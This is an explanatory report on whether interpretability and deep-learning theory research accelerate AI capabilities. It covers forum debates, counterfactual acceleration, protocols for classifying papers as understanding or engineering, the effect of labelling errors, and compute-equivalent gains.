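# Measuring whether research that aims to understand AI speeds up AI capabilities

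## What it would mean for understanding research to speed up AI

Understanding-oriented research in artificial intelligence (AI) mainly produces explanations or predictions of how AI models learn or work, while engineering-oriented research mainly produces methods, models or datasets that perform better. Since at least 2023, people who worry about the dangers of advanced AI have argued over whether understanding-oriented research helps engineers build stronger models sooner. Many of them do this research themselves, hoping to make AI safer, and would see faster progress as an unwelcome side effect. Economists study the more general question of how much basic research contributes to technology, and how soon.

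### Language models and the people who study them

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable weights, or parameters. It takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a fragment of a word) that could come next. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) describes any deep learning system, meaning one that learns with many-layered neural networks, by four components: an architecture, which fixes the form of the function; a dataset; a task, expressed as a number to minimise; and a learning rule. A language model's dataset is a huge body of text. The number to minimise, called the loss, is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that came next.

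Training starts from random weights. The computer runs a batch of text through the network, works out how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, and shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t))

Here θ stands for all the weights, L for the loss, ∇L for its slope with respect to each weight, and η for the step size, or learning rate. After very many such steps, the network predicts text well. Developers usually then train it on example conversations and on tasks that a program or a person can score.

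Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common rule of thumb for the main phase of training is six operations per parameter per token, so a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens of training text needs about 6 × 10²³ operations. Compute is expensive, so a method that reaches the same loss with half the operations is worth as much as doubling the budget. Algorithmic progress is improvement that comes from better methods rather than more compute. Researchers test finished models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks, such as solving mathematics problems or fixing software bugs. In this report, "capabilities" means how well AI models perform across general tasks, so no single benchmark is enough to measure them.

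Most large language models are transformers, an architecture that researchers at Google introduced in 2017. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers, called a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Within each layer, an attention mechanism moves information between positions in the text. The network computes three more vectors for every token: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the token's query with the key of each token up to that point, converts the results into proportions that add up to one, and mixes the values in those proportions. In "Anna missed the train because she overslept", the mixture at "she" can consist largely of information from "Anna". A text of n tokens has on the order of n² pairs to compare, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation needed for attention.

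Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained model and why it behaves as it does. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes the field's mechanistic branch as trying to understand the computational mechanisms that underlie a network's capabilities. A much-discussed example of such a mechanism is the induction head, which researchers at the AI company Anthropic described in 2022. A head is one of several attention calculations that run side by side in a layer. If "Ada Lovelace" appears early in a text and "Ada" appears again later, an induction head puts most of its weight on the token that followed the first "Ada", which makes "Lovelace" the likely continuation.

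The science of deep learning is the study of general regularities in how neural networks train, scale and generalise to data outside the training set. It includes work on scaling laws, which are simple curves that relate a model's loss to its size, data and compute. It also includes work on grokking, in which a small network memorises its training examples and much later abruptly starts to get unseen examples right. Simon and colleagues point out that researchers can record every weight and intermediate value in a network, and that the difficulty lies in the complexity of what they record.

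### The dispute

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, wrote *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023) as a supporter of the field. He thought it entirely plausible that a better understanding of modern AI systems would help other researchers make those systems significantly more capable. He guessed at the time that interpretability was not close to such insights, but he worried that if the field became good enough to matter for safety, researchers would start to stumble on serious capability improvements before the field delivered the safety benefits.

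*The risk reward tradeoff of interpretability research* (2023) argues that models nobody understands are harder to improve as well as riskier to rely on, so understanding them better would help with both problems. A commenter under Hobbhahn and Chan's *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research* (2023) went further and called the subject "all one tech tree", after the diagrams in strategy games that show which inventions lead to which others. The commenter compared it to quantum mechanics, which does not divide into a part for bombs and a part for reactors. On this view, a person's ability to improve a network and their ability to align it (to make it do what its designers intend) both grow roughly in proportion to how well they understand it. Some insights may help one more than the other, but the field would often learn which ones only years after publication.

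For a while, people who worried that understanding research speeds up AI had few examples. *Interpretability externalities case study*, a post on the forum LessWrong, provided one, a language-model architecture from December 2022 called H3. Its designers drew on the work on induction heads, and the computation it needs grows more slowly with the length of the text than attention's does.

One sceptical commenter on that post replied that other engineers had credited interpretability before, but that, as far as they knew, none of the resulting advances had contributed to state-of-the-art models or had held up as models grew. The commenter cited the "Bitter Lesson", computer scientist Rich Sutton's thesis that simple methods which exploit more computation beat methods which build in human insight. Asked for exceptions, commenters named attention itself, residual connections (shortcuts that carry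 a layer's input past the layer), layer normalisation (which keeps the network's internal values in a workable range) and better positional encodings (the signals that tell a transformer the order of its tokens).

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), Christopher Potts, who works on language and AI at Stanford, argues that sceptics are unfair to the field. His list of cases starts in 2013, when Zeiler and Fergus used a new method for explaining a network's outputs to find a state-of-the-art image classifier. If his account is right, the claim that no such work ever reached the state of the art is false, at least for the smaller models of that time. Potts also mentions researchers who studied the representations that transformers learned, saw the limits of the old positional encodings and designed ones that work for very long texts.

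A good part of the disagreement between Potts and the sceptics is about how to classify research. They agree that better positional encodings lasted, but disagree about whether the study behind them was interpretability. Potts says it was, "in a broad sense", and also counts free-form, ad hoc analysis of networks. On that definition, nearly every advance has some interpretability behind it, because engineers look at their networks before they change them. Far fewer advances qualify if the word covers only the structured work that appears under that name.

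The track record up to 2023 also doesn't show whether interpretability is harmless or merely immature. One of the worried commenters under Hobbhahn and Chan's post agreed that it had done close to nothing for capabilities, but said this was because it was "not good yet". People who hold either view would expect little effect by 2023, and they would expect different effects only if the methods improve.

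Other participants saw the influence in how engineers think about models. Chris Olah, a pioneer of interpretability, published widely read explanations of how image-recognition networks build complex features from simple ones, such as edges. Another commenter under Hobbhahn and Chan's post said that university courses on machine learning use this work constantly, and that researchers now talk about language models in terms they picked up from it. If so, the work influences thousands of engineers in the way a good textbook does, and that influence would rarely show up in citations.

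An opponent in the same thread doubted this, arguing that courses tend to include elegant material, while engineers get better by learning how to debug and use software libraries. The two came close to a wager. The opponent offered even odds that if someone asked good engineers for the ten best things to read, none of Olah's interpretability pieces would be among the ten named most often, and privately put the chance nearer four in five. The other would take the bet only at two to one in their own favour. They disagreed less than the tone of the exchange suggests, and this is one of the few places in the debate where anybody named an observation that would count against them. Diffuse influence is hard to test through citations, because its defenders expect few of them. Only surveys, or experiments on what engineers do with and without the knowledge, can distinguish it from no influence at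 all.

### Does science come before technology?

The fear that research to understand AI will speed up capabilities rests on what scholars call the linear model of innovation, in which basic research produces knowledge, applied research turns it into inventions, and firms develop the inventions into products. People usually trace the model to *Science, the Endless Frontier*, the 1945 report in which Vannevar Bush, who had directed American wartime research, urged the US government to fund basic science. Potts holds a strong version of it, writing that deep causal theories "always lead to transformative new hypotheses, techniques, and products".

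The usual objection is that technology often comes before the science that explains it. Simon and colleagues point out that steam engines helped to motivate thermodynamics, and that people developed aeroplanes largely by trial and error before there was much aerodynamic theory to guide them. Deep learning fits this pattern rather well. By their account, developers still train networks with methods found mostly by trial and error, and theory plays little part in daily practice. Goodfire's *Intentional design*, a statement of purpose from an interpretability company, calls the present state of AI a surprising anomaly because technology and fundamental science normally advance together. It looks less surprising given the history of the steam engine. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023) applies the objection to interpretability, arguing that the field has mostly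 explained phenomena, such as grokking, after other people had found them.

Theory can still help engineers. Aerodynamics arrived late and then led to better aircraft. Simon and colleagues see the beginnings of something similar in deep learning. Scaling laws now help developers decide how to allocate their compute, and other results let them tune settings such as the learning rate on a small model and reuse them on a large one. Both examples come from the science of deep learning. The forum dispute is nearly all about interpretability and barely addresses them, although they look like better evidence for the worried side.

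The effect is hard to measure because progress in capabilities also drives research that aims to understand AI. Engineers built the transformer, which gave interpretability researchers something to study, and more capable models attract more money and people to explaining them. Such research and capabilities would therefore grow together even if no explanation had ever helped an engineer, so a correlation between them over time is weak evidence that the research speeds up capabilities.

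### Four claims that people run together

"Interpretability speeds up AI" can mean at least four things:

1. The existence claim: at least one advance in capabilities drew on understanding-oriented research.
2. The share claim: such research accounts for a given share of past progress, say a tenth.
3. The marginal claim: one more unit of such research, for example one more researcher working for a year, brings capabilities forward.
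4. The comparative claim: that researcher-year brings capabilities forward by more than the same person would have managed by doing engineering.

No claim on the list follows from the one above it, and different evidence would refute each.

A single good case establishes the existence claim. Refuting it would mean showing, for every advance on a fixed list, that the engineers had their design before they knew of the relevant finding, or would have made the same choices without it. Dated code, drafts and interviews could show that. A citation cannot settle the question either way, because authors also cite work out of courtesy or to motivate a design after the fact. Anyone who argues about the existence claim also has to say beforehand what counts as an advance. The sceptic who answered the post on H3 did not dispute the credit that H3's designers gave, but denied that any advance of this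 kind had improved the best models and survived scaling, which is a stricter standard.

Estimating the share of AI progress that came from understanding-oriented research requires a measure of the total. Someone who doubts the figure of a tenth could list the innovations behind today's models, measure how much each one contributes, and show that those with a real link to understanding-oriented research add up to far less than a tenth. But the contributions are hard to add up when innovations depend on each other. If two components work only in combination, removing either one eliminates the whole gain, so each appears to account for all of it and the shares add up to more than the total.

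Whether an effect looks negligible also depends on the size of the unit being studied. In the thread under Hobbhahn and Chan's post, one commenter doubted that a well-known writer on AI explained more than 1% of the variation in capabilities, or even 0.1%. Someone replied that almost no individual reaches 0.1%, but that a whole field's publishing habits might change the speed of progress by something like 10%. Both figures are guesses, but they are compatible, so a field's effect may not be negligible even if each paper's is.

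The marginal claim is about the next unit of work, so an average over past research can mislead in either direction. The most useful findings may already have been made, or they may be still to come, as Soares expects. A reader of Soares's post gave a reason why demand for insight could grow. The reader had thought that most advances in machine learning, apart from scale, came from tinkering with architectures to see what worked. But each trial costs more as models get larger, and at some point it may be worth looking for ideas in interpretability instead.

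A commenter under *Interpretability externalities case study* argued that new insights have a large marginal effect on capabilities. Their reasoning was that capabilities work is easier than alignment and employs more people, so most uses of any insight will be for capabilities. Another reader objected that this does not follow, since a goal can be easy because there are many ways to reach it, and then one more way adds little. This seems right, and it is a good reason not to infer the size of the effect from the number of people who might use a finding.

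The marginal claim would be refuted if an outside change, such as a shift in funding, increased understanding-oriented research on some topics but not others, and the topics with more research produced no additional capability gains. An experiment could also refute it if teams with access to the findings did no better than teams without. Either study would have to be large enough to rule out an effect that would matter, because discoveries vary enormously in value and a sample of fifty ordinary papers can easily miss a highly valuable one.

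The comparative claim matters most to somebody who is choosing a career or awarding grants. In the thread under Hobbhahn and Chan's post, a university mathematician described colleagues who publish many papers at the big machine-learning conferences. The mathematician expected that, if persuaded to switch to interpretability, these colleagues would drift towards the kinds that also serve capabilities, but still thought this would be better than their current work. The mathematician therefore accepted the marginal claim but denied the comparative one. Another commenter gave a reason to deny it, arguing that improving on current training methods is hard, many people are trying, and a researcher who isn't aiming for better performance probably won't achieve it.

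The large number of people trying to improve AI also supports the opposite conclusion. When hundreds of engineers are testing the same ideas, losing one may delay nothing, while a finding in a small field may lead to an approach that nobody else was exploring. Data on gains per researcher-year, or on people who moved from one kind of work to the other, would help decide between these arguments. The answer will also differ from person to person. For example, interpretability doesn't draw a physicist away from AI engineering if they would otherwise have stayed in physics, so only the marginal claim is relevant to them.

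### What would have happened otherwise

The marginal and comparative claims both rest on a counterfactual, a statement about what would have happened had the research not been done or not been published. Acceleration is then a difference between two dates. If the world reaches a certain level of capability at time T, and would have reached it at time T′ without the research, the acceleration is T′ − T. A commenter under Soares's post used just this measure when imagining a world, five years on, in which interpretability software had moved capabilities up by six months. (The commenter thought the price worth paying, since everyone could then look inside their models.)

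A world where research was never done differs from one where it was done but not published. In *Why and When Interpretability Work is Dangerous*, NicholasKross (2023) imagines a laboratory that studies interpretability and reads everyone else's papers but publishes nothing. Its findings can speed up only the models it builds itself. A company that keeps its results private is similar, except that it may be building some of the strongest models in the world. Doing the research could then speed up AI a lot, even if publishing it would add little.

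In most such counterfactuals, somebody else eventually finds the same thing. Suppose progress is steady, and a finding immediately advances capabilities by g months' worth of ordinary progress. Without it, another group would have made the same finding d months later. The actual world is ahead for those d months, and then the counterfactual world makes the same jump and catches up. No level of capability therefore arrives earlier by more than the smaller of g and d. For example, if a discovery is worth six months of progress and somebody would have repeated it four months later, it brings any level of capability forward by at most four months. Levels that the actual world reaches only after those four months arrive no earlier than they would have otherwise. However, part of the lead can outlast the rediscovery if it attracts investment or speeds up later research.

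If a piece of research had not been done, others would sometimes have produced it soon after. One reader of the post on H3 mentioned two groups that independently developed similar techniques, at about the same time, for steering a language model by adding a vector to its internal values. Another reader, commenting on Hobbhahn and Chan's post, considered one of Olah's best-known tutorials replaceable because they had seen much the same explanation in the public materials of a Stanford course.

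Such cases raise the question of whether anyone's work makes much difference. *The Urgency of Interpretability*, by Anthropic's head Dario Amodei, comes close to saying no for AI as a whole. Amodei thinks the progress of AI is too powerful to stop, though people can still change the order in which things get built. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), from the AI safety company Conjecture, rejects this reasoning as an excuse for pushing capabilities. It lists the argument that others would do so anyway among those that fall short of the evidence needed to justify such a step. In the calculation, this is a disagreement about d. Amodei's picture holds for most single findings if d is a few weeks, but Conjecture's warning matters if d is several years.

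Researchers can't observe d directly, because once a finding is public, other groups have no reason to make it again, and the date when they would have made it is never recorded. They have to estimate d from near-simultaneous discoveries, or from results that one group kept secret until another group found them.

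## Sorting papers into understanding and engineering

Testing these claims on more than a few anecdotes requires a list of understanding-oriented research, and usually a list of engineering-oriented research for comparison. Potts and the sceptics already disagree about how to separate the two. Government statisticians and biomedical researchers have had to make similar distinctions for decades. Their rules show which mistakes to expect, though none would work for AI without changes.

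### Sorting by purpose

Many governments measure research and development using definitions from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* distinguishes three types. People do basic research mainly to learn about the foundations of phenomena, "without any particular application or use in view". Applied research also produces new knowledge, but for a specific practical purpose. Experimental development uses existing knowledge to create or improve products and processes. The manual also divides basic research into pure and "oriented" work. Researchers do oriented work expecting it to help with recognised or foreseen problems.

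The main criterion is how people expect to use the results. When a project is hard to classify, it also helps to ask how soon somebody could apply the results and in how many fields. In computing, the manual's example of basic research is a study of the properties of general algorithms for handling large amounts of real-time data. Studying what spammers do and why, in order to reduce spam, is applied research. A start-up that takes researchers' code and develops the business case for a marketing product is doing experimental development.

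The manual's types don't fit the question about AI, as the spam project shows. The project produces an explanation of how spammers operate, and it counts as applied only because of what the explanation is for. By the same rule, research on how a language model deceives its users is applied if the aim is to prevent the deception, and so is the search for a form of attention that takes less compute. The dispute is about whether work like the deception study helps work like the attention project, but the manual puts both in one class. The question about timing adds to the problem, because AI engineers can adopt a general finding within months, which makes even fairly fundamental work look close to application.

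The OECD's *Implications of software development for R&D measurement* (2025), a draft supplement to the manual, classifies the search for an effective machine-learning architecture as at best part of experimental development in most cases, even though practitioners may call it research. The exception is a separate project that only studies the features of models. In practice, the classification would often depend on how a company divides its work into projects. If engineers spend a month finding out why a large training run became unstable, their work is development when it is part of building the model, but may be research if it has its own project. Spending statistics based on this rule could miss much of the understanding-oriented work inside AI companies.

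Donald Stokes, in *Pasteur's Quadrant* (1997), rejected the idea that research for understanding and research for use lie at opposite ends of one scale. He asked separately whether research seeks fundamental understanding and whether it considers use. Niels Bohr studied the atom to understand it, without regard to use, while Thomas Edison worked on practical inventions without seeking fundamental understanding. Louis Pasteur did both, founding microbiology while he worked on practical problems such as wine-making. The fourth category, for work that seeks neither, has no famous scientist as its example, and the University of Notre Dame's *Pasteurs Quadrant* offers birdwatching instead. A scheme for sorting AI papers needs this category too, for literature surveys and policy essays.

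Stokes's grid suits AI better than the manual does, since interpretability for the sake of safety can count as both understanding and engineering. But very many papers would count as both, including much of interpretability and deep-learning theory and the many engineering papers that include a section on why their method works. Washington State Magazine's *Pasteur's Quadrant* explains that Stokes placed scientists by the relative importance of the two concerns in their work. This helps a little, but a paper's text is poor evidence of what its authors cared about most.

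The grid also leaves out the order of events. *Donald Stokes' Un-Named Quadrant*, a 2026 conference talk, separates cases where existing knowledge leads to a new use, as nuclear physics led to the atom bomb, from cases where an existing practice leads to new knowledge, as wine-making did for Pasteur. It proposes calling the first kind "Fermi's quadrant". Anyone measuring acceleration has to make this distinction, because knowledge can only speed up a use that comes after it.

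### Sorting by subject

Biomedical researchers have tried to classify research without judging motives. In the 1970s Francis Narin and colleagues sorted journals into four levels, from "basic research" through "clinical investigation" and "clinical mix" to "clinical observation". *An analysis of the evolution of science-technology linkage in biomedicine* (Ke, 2019) gives four reasons for not using these levels. Ke knew of no publicly available version, numerous journals have been founded since the 1970s, and the scheme omits many of the journals in MEDLINE, the main database of biomedical papers. Most importantly, every paper gets the level of its journal, although a journal like *Circulation* publishes both clinical trials and basic research on the heart. Such a scheme would not work at all for the big machine-learning conferences, because each of them accepts papers on theory, interpretability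 and new architectures.

Later methods score individual papers by their subject matter. Librarians at the US National Library of Medicine give every paper in MEDLINE a set of standard subject terms. Ke used a score that starts from these terms. An algorithm learns a vector for each term, so that terms which often occur on the same papers get similar vectors. It then finds the axis, a, that runs from terms for basic science (cells, bacteria, viruses, animals, chemical processes) to terms for people. A term's position is the cosine of the angle between its vector, v, and the axis, and a paper's score is the average over its n terms:

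score = (1/n) × Σ cos(vᵢ, a)

A score near −1 means basic research and a score near 1 means clinical research.

Simpler rules use the subject terms directly, and they differ in how they treat mixed papers. Ke (2020), in *Technological impact of biomedical research*, sorted 3.7 million papers from 1980 to 1999 into those with only human terms, those with only cell or animal terms, and those with both. By 2012, US patents had cited 4.5% of the purely human papers, 13.8% of the purely cell or animal papers and 18.8% of the mixed ones.

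The comparison between basic and clinical research therefore depends on how the mixed papers are classified. When they count as basic, patents cited 15.4% of basic papers and 4.5% of clinical papers, a ratio of more than three to one. An earlier rule by Weber classes any paper with a human term as clinical, which changes the figures to 13.8% and 9.4% and lowers the ratio to about 1.5 to one. AI research also has a large group of mixed papers, so their classification could change the results of an AI study by a similar amount.

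Subject terms would also be much less informative for AI papers. In biomedicine, it often helps to ask whether the researchers studied yeast or patients, but interpretability researchers and engineers study the same transformers.

A classifier can learn to tell understanding papers from engineering papers by their wording. *Translation Readiness Index* (McCarthy, Amarasiri and Gong, 2026) trained one on the titles and abstracts of 20,610 papers, of which 9,431 had a patent on the same invention. Given one paper with a patent and one without, the classifier ranks the one with the patent higher about 77% of the time. Papers with patents tend to describe designing and building things, while the others tend to describe observing and explaining them.

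Using such a score to separate engineering from understanding would be circular, because its labels come from patents, which are one of the outcomes that people want to explain. Similarly, someone who sorted AI papers by whether their results reached products would learn nothing by then comparing how often each group reached products. McCarthy and colleagues also warn that their score can undervalue fields whose influence runs through open-source software, which is how a good deal of AI research spreads.

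### How AI researchers draw the line

In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) call a work interpretability-oriented if it aims to explain or analyse an AI model. A work can be a method, model or benchmark as well as an analysis, so their definition is nearly as broad as Potts's. They call the work "actionable" to the extent that its insights lead people to decisions outside interpretability that they would not otherwise have made. They rate this on two scales: concreteness, or how precisely the action is specified, and validation, or how well its usefulness has been tested.

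Their examples of work that scores high on both scales include representation finetuning, which grew out of interpretability findings and is used to adapt trained models. Its main product is a training method, so it is engineering-oriented research. An analyst who counted it as interpretability would be treating the same item as both the understanding research and the engineering result whose link they were trying to measure. The two scales are still worth recording because they show how close a finding is to use, as long as raters keep them separate from the label.

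Simon and colleagues want a theory of deep learning to be fundamental, mathematical, predictive, comprehensive, intuitive, useful and humble, by which they mean explicit about where it fails. They are describing a mature theory, and hardly any single paper could meet all seven criteria. "Useful" is a risky criterion for sorting research, because a rater who insisted on it would exclude theory that never helped an engineer, and the remaining papers would make the field look more helpful than it is.

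Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, take their criteria for good science from the philosopher Thomas Kuhn. A theory should make accurate predictions, be consistent with itself and with other theories, apply beyond the cases that inspired it, rest on few assumptions, and lead to new phenomena and lines of research. They find that most AI research doesn't try to produce such theories, so it makes little sense to judge it by these criteria. They argue that even in mechanistic interpretability, most work describes what a trained model computes but doesn't explain why training made it compute that.

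But Kuhn's criteria measure the quality of an explanation, and a paper that offers a poor explanation still counts as understanding research. Any estimate of the gain per researcher-year has to include the time spent on such papers, because that time wasn't spent on engineering. Fruitfulness, like usefulness, also can't be scored until years later.

These definitions classify scaling laws differently. Simon and colleagues list them with the laws of Kepler and Hooke. Biderman and colleagues call loss prediction a notable exception in a field that rarely predicts anything, but they warn that researchers can predict by fitting a curve to past runs without understanding what produces it. Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *Position*, divides most machine-learning research into benchmark-driven engineering and idealised theory, and puts Chinchilla, the best-known scaling study, under engineering with GPT-3.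 Interpretability does not clearly fit either category, because most of it produces neither theorems nor leaderboard scores.

### A labelling protocol

A workable protocol can combine Stokes's separate questions with the OECD's advice to subdivide some projects. It can also take the biomedical move from journals to papers one step further, and label individual contributions. A contribution here is a result that the authors could have published alone. Many AI papers list theirs at the end of the introduction. If a paper has three, each gets a weight of one third, so that authors who slice their work finely don't count for more. Raters then give each contribution three scores:

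- **Stated aim:** do the authors say that they want to explain or predict how models behave, or to make models perform better?
- **Main product:** what can another researcher take away, an explanation or prediction, or a method, model or dataset that performs better?
- **Type of evidence:** do the experiments test a claim about how models work, for instance by disabling a component and checking for a predicted effect, or do they compare benchmark scores?

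The possible labels are understanding, engineering, both and neither. Raters choose a label based on the main product rather than the stated aim, because an engineer can easily add a sentence about understanding to the introduction, and a theorist can add one about practical benefits. If the product still looks mixed after the split, a rater can imagine that it had not improved performance at all. If the contribution would still be worth publishing, it goes under understanding.

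An analyst can use the other two scores to check how much the result depends on the mixed cases, by repeating the comparison with only the contributions on which all three scores agree. If the result changes as much as Ke's would when the mixed papers switch groups, the analyst should say so before giving the headline figure.

At least two raters should work independently from written instructions and report how often they agree before they discuss their differences. The plain percentage flatters them when one class is rare. Suppose two raters each label 20 out of 200 contributions as understanding, but they coincide on only 10. They also agree on 170 engineering contributions, so they agree on 90% of the total. A standard statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

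κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Two people who each picked 10% of the contributions at random would agree 0.1² + 0.9² = 82% of the time. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. This is a much better description of the two raters than 90% agreement, because each rejects half of the other's understanding labels.

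Raters should also finish labelling before anyone looks at how the research was later used. A rater who knows that a finding led to a faster architecture may well see it as engineering. It helps to give raters the first public version of each paper and hide its citation counts. These precautions don't work for famous papers, which any competent rater will recognise, but leaving those papers out isn't an option when they may account for most of the influence. Raters can at least mark the papers they recognised, so that the analyst can check whether those labels differ from the rest.

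A hundred thousand papers are too many for people to read this way, so a language model will have to label most of them. Researchers should give the model the same written instructions and compare its labels with human labels on a random sample of papers that weren't used to write the instructions. This test should measure sensitivity, which is the share of true understanding papers that the model finds, and specificity, which is the share of true engineering papers that it leaves out.

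The test sample has to be large. If 10% of papers are understanding-oriented, a random sample of 500 contains about 50 of them. A classifier that finds 40 of those 50 has a measured sensitivity of 80%, but its true sensitivity could plausibly be between 67% and 89%. To narrow that range, researchers can have humans read extra papers that look likely to be understanding-oriented, provided they reweight the results. They should also test old and new papers separately, since fashions in academic writing change.

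### Four hard cases

The main product column in the table decides the label.

| Contribution | Stated aim | Main product | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads: account of the mechanism | Understanding | Understanding | Understanding |
| Chinchilla: formula for the loss | Both | Understanding | Understanding |
| Chinchilla: the trained model | Engineering | Engineering | Engineering |
| muP: theory of how settings depend on width | Both | Understanding | Understanding |
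| muP: recipe for tuning large models | Engineering | Engineering | Both |
| Many variants: the winning design | Engineering | Engineering | Engineering |
| Many variants: why it won | Understanding | Understanding | Depends on the tests |

The 2022 induction-heads paper is the easiest to sort. Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic found, as Biderman and colleagues recount, that these heads form abruptly early in training. They also argued that the heads account for much of a model's ability to pick up patterns from its prompt. In one test, they changed the architecture of small models so that the heads could form more easily. A classifier that searches for new architectures might label this change as engineering, but its purpose was to test the explanation, so it counts as understanding. The engineers who later built H3 drew on the paper, but that doesn't change its label.

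Chinchilla needs splitting. Researchers at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text, and fitted a formula for the loss:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain no matter how large both became, and the other letters are constants that the researchers estimated from their runs. The formula shows how to divide a fixed amount of compute between a larger model and more text. The researchers then trained one large model, Chinchilla, in those proportions and compared it with rival models on benchmarks. The formula counts as understanding because it is a testable prediction, while the model is engineering. Simon and colleagues care about the formula, and Diaz-Rodriguez is describing a paper that also produced a strong model, so both can be right.

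The objection that a fitted curve explains nothing still stands. Scaling laws may be the best example of understanding-oriented research that helped engineers, so classifying them as understanding or engineering could decide a study's result. The safest course is to mark purely empirical laws as a subclass and report every comparison with and without them.

Maximal update parametrisation (muP) is a theory of how training settings should change as a network gets wider so that every layer keeps learning at a sensible rate. For example, with Adam, a widely used learning rule, doubling the width means halving the learning rate in the hidden layers. This rescaling lets engineers reuse a small model's settings on a large one. Simon and colleagues list muP among the examples of an emerging theory. The theory behind muP goes under understanding, and the tuning recipe goes under engineering.

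In the terms of *Donald Stokes' Un-Named Quadrant*, muP is a case for Fermi, because the knowledge came before the use. When a theory and its recipe appear in the same paper, labelling each contribution separately also shows a link that citation databases can't record, because a paper doesn't cite itself.

Engineers often train dozens of variants of a component, keep the one that performs best and only then analyse why. Research on gated attention, which adds a learned filter to the attention mechanism, went roughly this way. The winning design counts as engineering and the analysis as an understanding contribution. The evidence for the analysis is good if the researchers used their explanation to predict something new, such as which other variants would fail. If they only offered a plausible explanation for a result they already had, the evidence score should be "neither".

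If a paper explains a design that was found by trial and error, the explanation can't have helped to produce that design. A rater who labels the whole paper as understanding wrongly credits the explanation with the gain. Raters should therefore note whether the design or the explanation came first, whenever the paper reveals it. The explanation may still have influenced the next design, but that would be a separate link requiring its own evidence.

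### What labelling errors do to the answer

Even a fairly good classifier can distort the comparison badly. Take 1,000 papers of which 100, or 10%, are really understanding-oriented, and a classifier with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity:

| | Labelled understanding | Labelled engineering | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really understanding | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Really engineering | 90 | 810 | 900 |
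| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

Only 80 of the 170 papers labeled as understanding (47%) are correctly labeled. The classifier mislabels one in ten engineering papers, but there are nine times as many engineering papers as understanding papers, so the 90 mislabeled engineering papers outnumber the 80 correctly labeled understanding papers. As a result, understanding research appears to make up 17% of the literature, when its true share is 10%. For 90% of the understanding labels to be correct at the same sensitivity, the specificity would have to rise to about 99%.

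Now suppose that 10% of understanding papers and 20% of engineering papers influence a later leading model. Among the 170 papers labelled understanding, 8 of the 80 real ones are influential and so are 18 of the 90 impostors. That makes 26 out of 170, or about 15%. Among the 830 labelled engineering, 2 of the 20 misplaced papers and 162 of the other 810 are influential, which is about 20%. A true difference of ten percentage points has shrunk to four and a half. In general,

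observed gap = true gap × (c₁ + c₂ − 1)

where c₁ and c₂ are the shares of correct labels in the two groups, here 0.47 and 0.98. An analyst who knows both shares can divide by the bracket to recover the true gap, but this also multiplies the statistical uncertainty by more than two.

The formula assumes that the classifier's mistakes are unrelated to influence, but in practice they may be related. Successful engineering papers might be more likely to contain a long analysis of why the method works, which would mislead a classifier. Suppose that 40% of the 90 engineering papers mislabelled as understanding are influential, while engineering papers as a whole stay at 20%. The group labelled understanding then contains 44 influential papers out of 170, or 26%, and the group labelled engineering contains 146 out of 830, or 18%. Understanding research therefore appears more influential than engineering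 research, although it is actually half as influential.

The best remedy is to have people read every paper that the classifier labels as understanding. If they remove all 90 mislabeled papers, 10% of the remaining understanding papers are influential, against 19.8% of everything else, which is almost exactly the true gap. The correction works in both examples, and people have to read only 170 papers instead of 1,000. But it depends on the readers, and a pair who agree no better than the two raters with a kappa of 0.44 would leave many mislabeled papers in.

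## Measuring how much a research result improved AI models

After sorting contributions into understanding and engineering, researchers need to measure how much each one improved AI. Benchmark scores are a poor unit for this, because five extra points may be easy to gain on one test and very hard on another, and a test stops registering progress once models get nearly everything right. The compute needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance is a better unit. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) found that by 2019, newer methods could match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, with one forty-fourth of the original compute. Moore's law, a rule of thumb for progress in computer chips, would have made hardware only 11 times more efficient over the same period.

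### Compute-equivalent gain

The compute-equivalent gain of a new method is the factor by which it cuts the training compute needed for the same performance. "Method" here covers everything except the amount of compute, including the architecture, the learning rule and the split between model size and data. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines the gain as a function of compute, f(C). If an old method A reaches a given performance with C operations, the new method A′ reaches it with C/f(C). For example, if A needs 10²² operations and A′ needs 2.5 × 10²¹, then f(10²²) = 4.

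A function is more useful than the single number that most earlier work used for the gain, because the same method can help little on a small training run and a lot on a large one. It also makes part of the dispute about interpretability more precise. The sceptic who answered the post on H3 wanted advances that held up as models grew, which means f(C) must stay well above 1 when C is as large as the budgets of the best models.

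The simplest way to estimate f is an ablation, in which an engineer replaces one component of a modern model with that component's predecessor and trains both versions. The engineer then picks a loss that both versions reach and takes the ratio of the number of operations each needed to reach it. Gundlach and colleagues did this with a transformer of 3.6 million parameters, using a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version reached. They tried several learning rates for each version, since a component can look bad only because the settings suit its replacement.

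An ablation measures the gain at one scale, usually a small one. To find out how the gain changes, researchers train each method at many sizes and fit a curve to the best loss for each amount of compute:

L(C) = E + a × C^(−α)

E is the irreducible loss, as in Chinchilla's formula, and a larger α means that the loss falls faster as compute grows. Suppose the old method has constants a and α and the new one has a′ and α′. Setting the two losses equal gives the gain in terms of C′, the compute that the new method uses:

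gain = (a/a′)^(1/α) × C′^(α′/α − 1)

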